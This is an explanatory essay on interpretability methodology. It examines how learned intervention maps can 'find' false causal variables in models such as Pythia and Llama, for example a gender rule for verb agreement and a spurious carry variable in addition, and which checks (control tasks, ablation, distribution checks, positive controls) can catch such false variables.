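### Making gender control the verb

Their first task is a deliberately absurd one, in which the map should make the model continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The model, Pythia with 1 billion parameters, handles English agreement well and would not be expected to link a subject's gender to the number of its verb.

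Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 400 pairs, intervening at the last token of the subject, and tested it on 50 new pairs. They measured the effect with the log odds-ratio from CausalGym. The new map had a strong effect across layers, and a rotation had a weaker but noticeable one. The same happened in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, where the best layer scored 2.83 with the new map and 2.03 with a rotation, changing the odds by factors of about 17 and 8. In a medium-sized GPT-2, the new map scored 2.46 and a rotation scored about the same, 2.53. Rotations may have found the parasite feature there too, but Sutter and colleagues leave this open.

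Two easy checks should expose this variable. The first is to swap the whole hidden state at the subject. This transfers every difference between "man" and "woman" at that point, and the network should still continue with "is". The second is to swap between two feminine subjects. Under the invented rule, the output should then be "are", but the network outputs "is" without any edit, and the researchers trained the map to leave such cases unchanged.

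### A plausible false variable

The second task is more worrying than the gender rule, which nobody would seriously propose, because it uses a variable from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4 to get 11, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. If a network also has a carry variable, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

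Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but Mueller and colleagues had found only faint signs of a carry variable using rotations. Sutter and colleagues aligned the variable with the model using the more expressive map. They trained the map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 held-out pairs. A researcher could easily have concluded from this result that the model does compute a carry variable, in a form that rotations miss.

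They then kept the same two classes of sum, with and without a carry, and trained the map to change the answer by an arbitrary amount instead of 10. At layer 20, every amount from 1 to 9 worked, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No addition algorithm would change a sum by 7 because the final digits produce a carry. The model evidently represents whether there is a carry, or something that closely follows it, and also has directions that change a sum by various amounts. The map can connect the carry representation to any of these directions.

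### Looking at the landscape

The map's linear step acts on two coordinates, so Sutter and colleagues could plot the model's behavior across the plane they define. For each point on a grid, they took a random test prompt, moved its hidden state to that point and recorded how the output changed.

For the carry variable, sums with and without a carry form two clean clusters along one diagonal, both in a region where the model's answer stays the same. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 are separated along the other diagonal, away from the clusters. The plot for the gender rule is similar. In a comparison map of the same kind, trained on ordinary subject-verb number agreement, singular prompts lie inside the region where the model produces singular verbs, and plural prompts lie inside the region for plural verbs.

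When a variable is faithful, moving the state from the singular cluster to the plural cluster changes the verb. Moving between the false carry variable's clusters doesn't change the answer unless the map also moves the state in a direction that doesn't distinguish them. For a linear map, researchers can test this without a plot by repeating the swap along only the direction that distinguishes the clusters.

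Another check is possible because a carry is either present or absent. If a sum already has a carry, moving its activation further into the region for carries should leave the answer at 91, whereas a direction that adds 10 would change it to 101. Plotting the results separately for sums with and without a carry would show which happens.

The published comparison includes only one faithful variable, so it is hard to know how often real variables would produce a misleading plot. For example, a network might hold the same variable in several places, and moving one copy could then have little effect even though the network uses all of them.

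### Which controls catch the false carry?

Control tasks reveal this problem. Changing the answer by 7 is an arbitrary behaviour attached to real classes, much like the "dog" and "give" example, and the map learned it almost perfectly, so its selectivity would be close to zero. As with other control tasks, this doesn't prove that the original variable is false, but it means the high accuracy is not evidence for that variable.

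A false variable can pass the ordinary held-out test, and it might pass stricter ones too. In another experiment on Llama, Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "The movie was excellent and pleasant", followed by a prompt for the overall sentiment. They trained the map to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment as positive and food as negative, whatever the adjectives. Even on test sentences with entirely new nouns and adjectives, swapping between topics made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other.

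This isn't surprising, because the map relies on general features of the model. Llama recognises new food words as food, and the steering direction works whatever the words are. A check for side effects would have been more useful. Swaps between two nouns on the same topic, which should transfer nothing, still changed the odds by a factor of about 4.4.

Limits on the map's size don't help much, because the edit needs only two directions and a few hundred labels were enough to learn the gender rule. No one seems to have measured the description length of these maps. If changing a sum by 10 took far fewer labels than changing it by 7, that would suggest the model already makes the first connection. The high accuracy for every amount doesn't rule out such a difference, because the maps had 34,400 training pairs.

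Sutter and colleagues report no random-initialisation control. Such a control would probably make the false variable look better. A model with random weights is unlikely to have a direction that changes a sum by exactly 10, so a small linear map should do much worse there than in the trained model. The difference would be real, since training did create both directions, but it wouldn't show that the model connects them. Randomising only the feed-forward block in GPT-2 was much more informative, because the rest of the model still supplied a signal to read and a pathway to steer.

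The study also omits tests that combine several swaps, some of which the false carry could pass. If a researcher changed a final digit at an early layer so that the sum gained a carry, the value along the discriminative direction would presumably change to match, and copying that value into another sum would add 10 as predicted. Swapping the carry together with the sum of the tens digits might also work, because the two changes to the answer add up. A better test would use a case where a carry and a push of 10 would give different answers, as with the sums that already have a carry.

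### Removing the variable

If a network needs a variable, removing it should make the network worse at the task. Sutter and colleagues tested this by deleting the map's two-dimensional subspace from the hidden state at layer 20. Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they deleted random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 over ten trials.

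The result for the learned subspace is about 2.5 standard deviations below the random average, so the subspace may contribute a little. But the effect is tiny compared with what losing the carry should cause. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry, so a model that never carried would get about 45% of random sums wrong, and one that always carried would get about 55% wrong.

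The usual objection is that networks can compensate. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier findings that later components of a language model sometimes take over when researchers remove an earlier one. A model with a second copy of the carry could also continue almost unaffected. Sutter and colleagues therefore call the small drop strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use the subspace.

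Researchers could calibrate the test by removing a variable of similar size that the model is known to use. If accuracy survived this as well, the first result would be little evidence that the model doesn't use the candidate variable. If removing the candidate variable caused a large drop in accuracy, this would show that the model needs something in the subspace, which may not be that variable.

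Ablation can't be used on the gender rule in the same way, because the model never follows that rule, so there is no accuracy for ablation to reduce.

### Do edited states look natural?

Another possible warning sign is a hidden state that the network would never produce by itself. Such a state could trigger pathways that the network doesn't normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that interventions often produce such states (*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*).

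Even swapping the right coordinate can produce a state outside the natural range. Suppose all natural states lie in a disc of radius r centred on the origin, with the base at the top, (0, r), and the source at the right edge, (r, 0). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues show that swapping coordinates will eventually produce states outside almost any region of natural states, unless the region's boundaries form a box aligned with those coordinates. They also tested three popular methods, including the version of DAS that Wu and colleagues applied to Alpaca, and found that in each case the edited states differed more from natural states than two sets of natural states differed from each other.

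Many of these differences are harmless. If later layers respond only to the sign of a variable, an unusually large value has the same effect as an ordinary one. Changes along directions that don't affect later layers are also harmless if the claim is only about the output. Grant and colleagues worry about edits that activate a hidden pathway and still produce the predicted answer, or that cause a change the test doesn't measure. Whether a difference matters depends on the claim, since a change along a direction that one matrix maps to zero can still matter for a claim about individual neurons within that layer.

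One method adds a term to the training loss that keeps edited states closer to natural ones. On Alpaca, it reduced the differences between the two without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. A version applied only to the variables' directions also improved results outside the training distribution on synthetic tasks. The added term makes learned interventions more trustworthy in general, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a parasite feature.

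The gender rule illustrates this, because the steering direction for verb number is active whenever Pythia reads a plural subject. If an edit starts from "The man", adds something feminine and moves the state towards plural, the result may look much like the natural state for "The women". Sutter and colleagues make the general point that an edited state can be one the model often reaches, but from other inputs. Comparing edited states with all natural states would not detect this. It would be better to compare them with natural states from inputs that have the same values for the other variables, here a singular subject.

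### Testing the tests on known systems

Each check so far can accept a false variable or reject a true one, and nobody knows the correct explanation of a language model to compare the results against. A positive control is a system whose variables researchers know by construction. A good method should accept the correct explanation of such a system and reject wrong ones.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems of this kind, including a gas of simulated particles that follows a gas law, a transistor-level simulation of the MOS 6502 processor, and a transformer whose weights come from a program that ranks numbers. For each system, they wrote down the correct explanation and how it maps onto the system's parts, then broke the system, the explanation or the mapping in known ways. They compared more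 than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid.

They also planted failures in six small systems. In one, a variable that the explanation omits affects the result through an exclusive-or. In another, the explanation is wrong about intermediate states that never occur on ordinary inputs. They ran every measure 100 times on the valid and invalid versions and checked whether its scores differed significantly:

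| Measure | Planted failures detected |
|---|---|
| IIA | 2 of 6 |
| Causal abstraction error, without disturbing omitted variables | 4 of 6 |
| Causal abstraction error, in full | 6 of 6 |

IIA checks only the final output and takes new values only from other runs of the system. Causal abstraction error, which Méloux and colleagues introduced, sets one or more variables to values drawn from their whole range. It then measures how far the system's variables are from the values the explanation predicts. The full version sometimes also adds noise to the parts of the system that the explanation omits. If the explanation is right to omit them, the noise should not change anything it describes.

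For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell valid from invalid explanations almost every time, but rare errors take more to detect. One wrong explanation of the ranking transformer failed only when the first number was the smallest, which happens on average in one of every ℓ lists of length ℓ. Detecting it reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions, or 38 for a list of 15. The number needed depended on how rare the error was and very little on the size of the transformer.

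The noise test would complement ablation, which removes the claimed variable and checks whether the network stops working. The noise test disturbs everything else and checks whether the network still works. If Llama computes its carry somewhere outside the map's subspace, noise there should change its answers, which would expose the false variable. The test requires an explanation that covers everything the network needs, including the digits themselves. A correct explanation can also fail the test, because a network may break down when most of its hidden state is noise.

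The benchmark doesn't show how well the new measure would work on a trained alignment map, because none of the ten systems has one. Méloux and colleagues warn that a sufficiently contrived mapping could pass the measure, just as the lookup-table map from the first section would pass IIA.

Training a small network on a known task isn't enough to create a positive control, because the task doesn't determine which variables the network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then searched every group of neurons for the variables of two different algorithms. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, each in several places. The search used no learned map, so a learned map can't explain this result.

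The best existing positive controls for learned interventions are probably the networks described earlier that researchers trained to follow one of two equivalent formulas. *Parasite Features* suggests a useful addition through a thought experiment, which adds one neuron to a language model that handles verb agreement. The neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the rest of the model or its answers. Sutter and colleagues use this model to explain how a map could make gender control the verb, but researchers could also build it. A reliable method should find that grammatical number controls the verb and that the added neuron does not.
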